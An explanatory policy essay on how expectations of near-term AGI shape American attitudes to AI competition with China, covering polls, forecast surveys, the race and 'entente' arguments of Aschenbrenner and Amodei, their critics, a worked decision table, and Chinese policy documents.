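# How Expectations of Near-Term AGI Shape Attitudes to US-China AI Competition

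## AGI, timelines and the rivalry between the United States and China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, such as writing software or running a research project. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has an official definition, and AI developers disagree about the threshold as much as forecasters do.

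AGI has become a subject of foreign policy because the United States and China are the two countries with the best chance of building it. Many people in the American debate argue that the United States must do something about China because AGI is close, but they disagree about what to do. Some people who expect AGI within a few years want to develop it as fast as possible so that China does not get there first. Others with the same expectation want to cut China off from advanced chips, or want both countries to slow down. People who expect AGI late are no more united. Any argument from a timeline to a policy therefore relies on further premises, whether or not they are stated.

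In AI, a person's "timeline" is their belief about when AGI will arrive. Short timelines put AGI within about five years, and long timelines put it well over a decade away. Frontier models are also central to the debate. These are the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary today.

### From China's 2017 plan to the talks of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan predates ChatGPT by five years and covers AI in general, so it is not evidence that China committed early to pursuing AGI.

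The United States responded most forcefully with export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, reasoning that a country short of such chips would struggle to train frontier models. Successive administrations have since both tightened and loosened the rules.

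In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan combined lighter regulation at home with a drive to sell American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Selling to allies is part of what specialists call diffusion, which means spreading a country's AI products through its own economy and abroad, as opposed to reaching AGI first. "Beating China" therefore covers several policies, and a voter or an analyst may want only some of them, though a government may adopt them all.

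After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold an official dialogue, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The chip controls remain in place alongside the talks.

### Four attitudes that polls run together

Commentators often sort people into "hawks" and "doves" on AI and China. At least four attitudes hide under those labels.

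Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to reach a capability before a rival, so it concerns America's own speed. Denial means keeping a rival from frontier capability, chiefly by restricting its access to chips, and it concerns the gap between the two countries. Someone may favour denial because a wider gap would let American companies take more time over safety. Permissive policy means light or no domestic regulation of AI developers. It is separate from the question of whether to sell chips to China, although the word "deregulation" can cover both. A politician who dislikes all rules on AI companies may well want to lift the export controls too, which is the opposite of denial. Wanting to slow down is also distinct from wanting to cooperate with China, since a country can slow down alone.

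Most polls measure something close to one of these attitudes and leave readers to guess at the others. Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, asked US adults in June how important it is that the United States leads in AI development. Respondents who answer "very important" support that goal, but the question doesn't establish whether they would pursue it by racing, by denying China access to technology or by subsidising universities.

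People also combine these attitudes in ways that a single hawk-to-dove scale cannot represent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The prevailing wish was also to slow AI down, and more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Some respondents may be contradicting themselves, but a person can consistently want both a faster pace than China's and a slower pace overall if he thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it, or that China can be persuaded to slow as well.

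People can support denial without supporting permissive policy at home, as a May 2024 poll shows. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that majorities of a nationally representative US sample supported restricting the export of advanced AI technology and making AI companies legally liable. Because both majorities came from the same sample, at least some respondents must have supported both policies. The combination therefore exists outside think tanks, although the export question is a loose measure of denial because, as the pollsters summarise it, it covered advanced AI technology in general and did not single out chips or China.

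The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults. In it, 60 percent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI at the level of human experts, while 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. If both figures refer to the full sample, at least 33 percent must see competition as a good reason to build such AI and still want its development to be slow and heavily regulated.

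Few people choose no regulation of AI when pollsters offer it on its own. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78 percent of 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards for the most advanced systems, while 8 percent preferred no regulation. Respondents even preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, by 63 percent to 17. However, the question as published mentioned no downside to the standards, such as a lost lead over China. Competition with China is also a lower priority for the public than human control of AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports on a poll from autumn 2026 in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

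### When different groups expect AGI

The dates in circulation run from next year to never.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives some of the earliest forecasts for AGI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI that takes over AI research in 2027 and reaches superintelligence soon after. The group thought 2027 was one of the likeliest single years for AGI, but its members' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were later. Readers often mistook the title for the group's central forecast. Some leaders of frontier AI companies also have short timelines and expect AGI within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, a US policy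 research organisation. Language models drafted most of the study's text under the direction of researchers who checked it.

The best-documented forecast of a late arrival for AGI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of experts, including AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters, who have outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. In the April and May 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent and, assuming it arrives by then, gave 2050 as the median year.

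The public tends to expect AGI far sooner. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which draws on the survey of 2,000 adults above, reports that 49 percent expect expert-level AI within two years and the same share expect superhuman AI within five. Earlier surveys of Americans also found short timelines. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. Its *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. In the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, the median estimate was only two years to AGI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample.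 By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that most Swedes do not expect AI ever to do every job as well as a human.

The table also includes the forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, as shown in the site's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| Group | Sample and date | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
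| AI Futures authors | Five authors, April 2025 | AI that takes over AI research, then superintelligence | 2027 among the likeliest years; medians later |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
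| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same panel and dates | Same | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | "Expert-level AI": as good as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks | 49% expect it within 2 years |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 1,099 US adults, May–July 2023 | The bare term, with no definition | Median of 2 years |
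| GovAI | 2,000 Americans, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median respondent: 54% likely by 2028 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedes, June–October 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 71.6% say never; 13% within 10 years |

Some specialists expect AGI sooner than the institute's panel does. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, the median estimate was 2032.

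One way to judge the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI is to check how well its members predicted a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can carry out. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts probably underestimated progress on this measure. This does not mean they are equally wrong about AGI, because their definition covers every desk occupation and caps the cost, and AI may succeed at software years before it meets both conditions.

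The public's forecasting record is worse. In mid-2023, the public's median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years, by mid-2025. Nearly a year after that date, the experts on the panel still placed AGI decades away.

### Why the figures lie so far apart

Much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from differing definitions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines that can fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent, the forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by another ten to fifteen years.

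The gap between the expert panel and the American public shrinks once their definitions of AGI are taken into account. Panelists at the Forecasting Research Institute had to imagine a product on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in law, accountancy, engineering and all other desk work. AIMS respondents saw only the words "artificial general intelligence". Many of them had just tried ChatGPT in 2023 and may have thought an AI that can talk about anything was general enough. The same respondents estimated that "human-level" AI was five years away, which suggests that they took AGI to be something weaker.

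GovAI resisted this explanation for its own survey. Its researchers pointed to a 2017 pilot study that used another definition and again found Americans more optimistic than experts. The median respondent gave a 44 percent chance that computers with the intelligence of an average human being would exist by 2027. The experts in the comparison, however, had considered machines better than all humans at all tasks, which is a much higher bar. The pilot therefore shows that Americans give early dates under more than one wording, but not that the public and the experts would still disagree if they had the same thing in mind.

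Metaculus forecasts for AGI depend on how the site defines it. Sarma and colleagues observe that some of its criteria include robotics thresholds, so a system that works only on a computer may not qualify. The site also runs a question on "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests. In July 2026 the forecast date for that question was August 2028, four years before the date for the first general system. Sarma and colleagues find that expected dates have moved closer in recent years across expert surveys, markets and models, but on Metaculus the large shift to earlier dates happened before 2024. In December 2023, the Sentience Institute recorded a Metaculus date for AGI of August 2032, within two months of the current one. The date for weakly general AI was March 2026 at the time and has since slipped by more than two years.

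How pollsters treat people who answer "never" matters just as much. The Swedish study included them. Of 938 respondents to the question on jobs, 71.6 percent said that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, so the median answer is "never" and there is no median year. Among the 28 percent who expect it to happen, about 46 percent expect it within ten years, and the median falls between 11 and 15 years. If the study had reported only this group, a newspaper could have written that Swedes expect human-level AI in the late 2030s without misquoting any figures.

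More respondents in the Swedish survey expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9 percent) than expected machines that do every job as well as a person (28.4 percent). Taken literally, these answers make little sense together, but respondents who read "all types of jobs" were probably thinking of nurses, priests and plumbers rather than of intelligence. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording pushed respondents towards scepticism. The result is also less certain because only a quarter of the people they invited took part.

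Conditional questions hide the doubters in a different way. The panel's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80 percent likely. To recover an ordinary forecast one has to multiply. On the condition, experts give 25 percent by 2039, and 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent. For 2050 the product is 40 percent and for 2065 it is 60 percent:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

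AGI therefore has a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions, but that year is certainly later than the headline estimate.

The forecast is also about expert opinion, because panelists predict whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Experts might agree on this only after AGI has existed for some time, or before it exists. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar confusion between opinion and outcome in the reporting of another question from the same panel. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would one day describe progress as "rapid", but the institute's text presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. If 30 percent of future panelists will choose "rapid", it doesn't follow that rapid progress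 is 30 percent likely. The institute corrected the wording.

Leading descriptions can also influence answers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development, has a stake in the subject of its survey. Its respondents read that several named companies are working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. People who have just read this are unlikely to choose a distant date. The options also included "already exists", so the 49 percent who expect expert-level AI within two years may include people who think they are using it now. In a poll by Dupont and colleagues sixteen months earlier, 55 percent of Americans thought that AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Part of the difference may be a real change in opinion during a period of fast progress,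 but nobody can say how much because the questions differ.

### What a median leaves out

A survey that reports one year per group omits most of what its respondents could have said. Surveys commonly get more detail in one of two ways. GovAI fixed the years (2028, 2038, 2068) and asked for probabilities. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older expert survey by Müller and Bostrom, fixed the probabilities at 10, 50 and 90 percent and asked for a year, with "never" as an option. It went online in 2025, although its list of years starts at 2012. Among respondents from an AGI conference, the median years were 2022, 2040 and 2065. Their average year for the 50 percent mark was 2073, because nobody could pick a date before the present and a few picked dates many centuries away. Forecasters prefer the median because such answers distort it less, but it is still only a single point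 in the range of answers.

Suppose two officials both give 2036 as their median year for AGI. A poll that asked only for the median would record the same answer from both, even though their forecasts differ widely. The first thinks that current methods will either reach AGI very soon or stall. She gives 30 percent to AGI by the end of 2029, little to the years just after, and 25 percent to its arriving in 2070 or later. The second expects steady progress with many obstacles. He gives 2 percent to AGI by the end of 2029 and 90 percent by 2042.

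Suppose they must decide whether to fund a crash programme to protect frontier models from theft. It costs 1 unit and is worth 10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, but nothing otherwise. She gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then, so her expected benefit is 0.30 × 10 = 3, three times the cost. He gives it a 2% chance, so his is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, well below the cost. She also has more reason than he does to fund projects that mature after 2050, such as a new generation of chip factories, because she considers a long delay far more likely. Both could accurately be said to have "medium timelines", but that description would not help predict which projects each would support.

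For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts for building scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They propose that governments revise their plans when specific thresholds are reached, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research. They also warn that decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently because they have different goals and face different risks. An official who most fears Chinese dominance and one who most fears losing control of the technology could agree on every probability above and still recommend opposite policies.

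## The argument that a near AGI requires a race

The case for racing begins with a forecast and ends with a policy. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is near.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
3. China could build it first.
4. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
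5. Faster American work would prevent a Chinese lead.
6. The United States should therefore race.

Only the first premise concerns timelines, and advocates rarely set out the other four. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz says the debate usually goes straight to whether America should race and leaves the rest as background. The second premise is especially demanding because a country could be far ahead of its rivals and still lack a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a position that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination".

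### Aschenbrenner's essay and Amodei's "entente"

The best-known statement of the argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Automated scientists would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argued that China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously, because it builds power stations faster than the United States and could steal the algorithms it had not invented. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robot police and soldiers would never refuse an order or join a coup.

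Aschenbrenner wants America to have a lead partly so that it can pause to work on safety. He expects the most dangerous period to be the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and thinks developers may need to stop for six months during it to make sure they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could stop that long without losing its lead, but a country two months ahead probably couldn't. He calls an early safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He would instead offer China a deal once America is clearly going to win. China would accept limits on proliferation in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

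Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", a term that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces to a draft from RAND. In the passage that Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies scales up its AI quickly and blocks its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses AI to achieve military superiority and offers the technology's benefits to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries are better off accepting the same bargain than fighting. Amodei allowed that the coalition's lead might be only temporary, and he was more specific than most advocates about what to do with it.

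Shortly after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its assets at over $1.5 billion. He therefore profits from the build-out he called for, although he is unlikely to have bet on it without believing his own forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's predictions that came with dates and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Washington loosened its export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security.

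Amodei's views have changed more visibly. He told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that democracies had to stay ahead because he doubted that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI well, and because without a lead the two sides would be caught in a race. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he still described keeping the Chinese Communist Party from the lead as an "existential imperative". But he ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second among those who might abuse it, and also listed AI companies, including his own. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release. In September he called for the whole industry to pace itself.

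Amodei expected powerful AI within a few years throughout this period, so a change in his timeline can't explain the shift. He attributes it to the risks becoming concrete, above all through what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. He still opposes selling chips to China, so he hasn't dropped the second half of the entente.

The argument had its greatest influence in Washington under Joe Biden. According to Transformer, policy circles there adopted the ideas, after the release of ChatGPT, that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Several of Donald Trump's officials then kept the language of a race but dropped the premise that AGI was imminent. Their race is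 for market share, which would make sense even if AGI never came. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

### How large a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example of a decisive advantage. By his account, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

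If a century of technological progress takes only a decade, as Aschenbrenner suggests, progress is ten times as fast as before. A two-year lead is then worth 20 years of technology at the old pace, about what the coalition had over Iraq. But a two-month lead is worth only 20 months, and weapons 20 months newer aren't ordinarily enough to defeat a great power. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough, but this requires a further assumption, such as that early superintelligences could disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. His claim that a lead of years would be decisive is much stronger. Yet the lead may well be only months. In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind until it steals an American model.

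Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and far better missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a first strike has to destroy practically every weapon, and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move launchers at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

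Amodei isn't sure that AI could defeat the nuclear deterrent, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on the deterrent. He adds that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which its government would consider launching a missile. This may be a good argument for guarding against the deterrent's failure, but whether it justifies racing depends on the downsides of racing.

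A race could lead to war. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If Beijing thought Washington was about to neutralise China's deterrent, it might attack first, even if Fearon is right that this is impossible. Aschenbrenner accepts the danger and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in the early period. Appearing close to AGI becomes more dangerous as belief in the second premise spreads in both capitals.

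Mateusz asks what the United States would do with a large lead that fell short of domination. In the 1950s America was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but did not strike Moscow. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases reflect what Americans were willing to sacrifice more than what they were able to do, and Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would let America win with little sacrifice. But his answer works only if the advantage is overwhelming from the start, because otherwise rivals have time to catch up. A sceptic quoted by the Lowy Institute makes this point by noting that America soon lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", a contest with no end point.

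### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

Aschenbrenner's case that China could catch up begins with hardware. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip delivered two to three times less performance for the money than an Nvidia equivalent, a gap that a determined government could overcome by spending more. He thought electricity would matter more in the end, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Amodei, by contrast, thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that AI will probably become powerful during that time.

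Theft could close the gap much faster. Aschenbrenner expected American companies' algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought somebody could explain the essentials of those algorithms in an hour-long call, and that Chinese spies could easily get into the companies. A thief who took a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would not need the algorithms. If the model could do AI research, the thief could use it to start another intelligence explosion, and might finish it sooner by taking fewer precautions.

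Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that frontier companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the leader, with computing power as their main limit. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. The leader therefore keeps its advantage in hardware after a theft but loses any months it gained by working faster on the model itself. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down before anything else, because otherwise faster American work gives Chinese spies a better model to steal.

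A second weakness of speeding up to gain time is that China may speed up too. Suppose China is 12 months behind and both countries double their pace. The technical distance between them stays the same, but China now covers it in six months, so America loses half of the time that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety. Faster American work lengthens the lead only if China does not respond in kind, and Mateusz thinks it probably would, much as the Manhattan Project prompted a Soviet bomb. Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race whatever America does. Whether that is true depends on what China's leaders want, which has to be established with evidence from China rather than assumed.

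Amodei has a better reason to think that speed matters. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the first country whose AI speeds up research may pull ahead. If America reaches that stage six months before China and its research then runs five times faster, it will make what used to be 30 months of progress before China gets there, and the technical gap will grow fivefold. But if China's research then speeds up just as much, China will reach each later stage six months after America did. America's large advantage at each stage would therefore last six months. To make it permanent, America would have to use it within that time or improve so quickly that China's delay grows, and nobody knows whether AI research will allow that.

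Many measures that protect a lead do not require faster development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which considers an American lead of one to two years, recommends preserving the advantage in computing power, guarding secrets from espionage and competing hard on applications. Someone who accepts the first four premises could adopt all three measures without having the companies work any faster than they do now.

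It is also unclear who would get to use the lead. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they might have held a model back for many months. Each of these three companies has another American company as its closest competitor. Even with a two-year national lead over China, each could therefore still feel it had no time to spare, unless the government made them all stop together.

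### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship could become permanent. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers changed sides or people rebelled, and an army of obedient machines would rule out both. He cites the internment of the Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong as evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party does with power. He doesn't claim that American values are correct. He says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a system that can discover its mistakes and change course. He grants that China might leave other countries alone, but doesn't want to rely on that.

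Amodei reaches a similar view because he thinks China, more than any other country, combines strength in AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. He thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Even a balance of power between the US and China would not protect them, because a government with powerful AI could repress a population without it.

That last point weakens the argument for racing as much as it strengthens the case against the Communist Party. If China represses its own people whether it comes first or second, the repression is not a consequence of losing the race. An American victory would spare them only if the United States intervened in China, and under Aschenbrenner's proposed deal it would promise not to. The two outcomes would then differ mostly in what happens to people outside China, and his evidence about that is thinner.

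American control of AGI would also be dangerous. Mateusz warns that it could concentrate power in a small group of officials and developers, and so destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Amodei shares some of this worry, because the usual safeguard against an unlawful order is that somebody refuses to carry it out, and a drone army needs very few operators. An American lead would give control of AGI to whoever governed in Washington at the time, or to whichever company built it first. Whether that is reassuring depends on one's view of American institutions, and people in other countries may see it differently from Americans.

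In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the comparison, arguing that the entente is against America's security interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He calls the contest a suicide race in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because the winner would not control it. Even someone who deeply distrusts the Chinese Communist Party could accept this argument.

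### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps favors faster development for reasons almost unrelated to beating China. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when no government can tell how far its rivals have got. She starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival is arming to attack or to defend itself assumes the worst and arms too. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, which saw crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to count than missiles, so the uncertainty could be worse. Faster development would shorten this period and leave less time for a fatal mistake.

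She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for instance to estimate how a blockade would affect the other side's domestic politics or how an opponent would interpret a military exercise. Even if each country ran its own system, shared testing methods might bring their forecasts closer together.

The first part of this argument holds only if moving faster doesn't raise the annual risk of war enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter wait for AGI. Suppose that each year before AGI carries a 1 percent risk of war by miscalculation. The total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years and just under 10 percent over 10 years. But if the faster pace frightens governments and doubles the annual risk to 2 percent, the total over 10 years is again about 18 percent. Kreps therefore makes speed conditional on transparency. Rivals would need to see published evaluations,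 the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She recognises that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage.

This condition sets Kreps against Aschenbrenner, who wants the laboratories closed to outsiders to protect the lead. Her argument depends on outsiders being able to see what is happening inside them. A government could perhaps disclose what its models can do and keep the weights secret, but it could not follow both proposals in full. Kreps rejects the idea that AGI would be a secret weapon for whoever builds it first, and her essay gives little support to anyone who wants to race for that reason.

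She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, an unusually long timeline for an advocate of speed. In the next chapter, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, yet he argues against unbridled competition.

### An illustrative decision table

The premises matter to different degrees, and some rough numbers make it easier to see which ones decide the question. Let a world in which the United States reaches AGI first be worth 1 and a catastrophe, such as a lasting loss of control over AI or a devastating war, be worth 0. A world in which China gets there first is worth *v*, somewhere in between. Suppose that if no catastrophe happens, racing gives the United States a 90 percent chance of being first and slowing down gives it 60 percent. Slowing down still carries a 5 percent risk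 of catastrophe. Racing carries a risk *r*, which is the figure people disagree about. The expected values are:

Racing: (1 − r) × (0.9 + 0.1v)

Slowing: 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4v)

| | China first is far worse (v = 0.3) | China first is somewhat worse (v = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing, 5% catastrophe risk | 0.684 | 0.836 |
| Racing, if it carried no catastrophe risk | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| Racing, 20% catastrophe risk | 0.744 | 0.776 |
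| Racing is better if its risk is below | about 26% | about 14% |

If two people both put the risk of racing at 20 percent, the one who thinks a Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one should race, and the one who thinks it would be only somewhat worse should slow down. They agree about the technology and may well agree about when AGI will arrive. Someone who sees no difference between the two winners should race only if the risk is no higher than the 5 percent risk of slowing down. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should accept a risk of up to 37 percent.

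The dispute about decisive advantage also affects *v*. If AGI gives its first owner an advantage for only a few years, coming second is only a setback and *v* is close to 1, even for someone who strongly dislikes the Communist Party. The disputes about theft and speed affect the 90 percent figure. If China steals the model or races in response, so that racing gives the United States only a 70 percent chance, the highest acceptable risk falls from 26 percent to 13 percent in the first column and from 14 percent to 8 percent in the second. The table leaves out any agreement between the two countries, which would change the figures for slowing down.

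The date of AGI affects this calculation only by changing the probabilities, and an early date doesn't always change them in favour of racing. If AGI comes soon, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it, which makes haste more dangerous. China will also have had less time to catch up in chips. If the United States therefore had an 80 percent chance of being first even if it slowed down, racing would gain it very little, and with *v* at 0.3 the highest acceptable risk would fall from 26 percent to about 12 percent. An early date does favour racing if one believes that China could steal a model tomorrow and that only a quick American victory would prevent this, but that conclusion depends mostly on the belief about theft.

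The expected date of AGI also affects how long a government can wait before it chooses. A government that expects AGI in 2050 can spend years finding out how large *r* is. Amodei describes a smaller-scale version of this, in which Anthropic asked only for transparency rules while the risks were still unclear, and for binding rules once it thought they had become clear. A government that expects AGI in 2028 has to act on the estimates available now, which range from well below the thresholds in the table to well above them.

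## What China's government, companies and public expect of AGI

Whether China is trying to build AGI is a separate question from whether it could build AGI first, though advocates of racing often support the claim that it could by saying that it is already trying. China might try but lack the chips, or it might build AGI without planning to if ordinary improvements to language models turn out to be enough. Its leaders' intentions still matter because they affect how China would respond if the United States sped up or slowed down.

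### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ Initiative, is the main official account of what Beijing wants from AI. Its targets are for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also covers crop breeding, elder care and city planning. As Transformer notes, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

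Beijing released its 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan. General AI gets half a sentence, in a passage on algorithms. In Euclera's English translation, the passage encourages work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It sets no date or budget for this and makes nobody responsible for it.

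Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, instead argues that planners who spend so few words on AGI in 140 pages probably don't understand what it would mean. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, compares the plan with the government's 2026 work report, which sets out priorities for the year and doesn't mention AGI. She infers that officials consider AGI a worthwhile research goal that will take years. Her reading fits both documents, but an omission from a public report is weak evidence of what officials privately expect.

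Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published before the plan, makes the main case for the other side. It argues that AGI has been a goal since the national AI plan of 2017, which listed mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. Trivium's "first" therefore needs some qualification. The Jamestown article also treats the AI+ Initiative's adoption targets as targets for "applied AGI". This is doubtful, because a 70 percent adoption target measures only how widely people use the technology, and China could meet it with phones and agents that fall well short of AGI.

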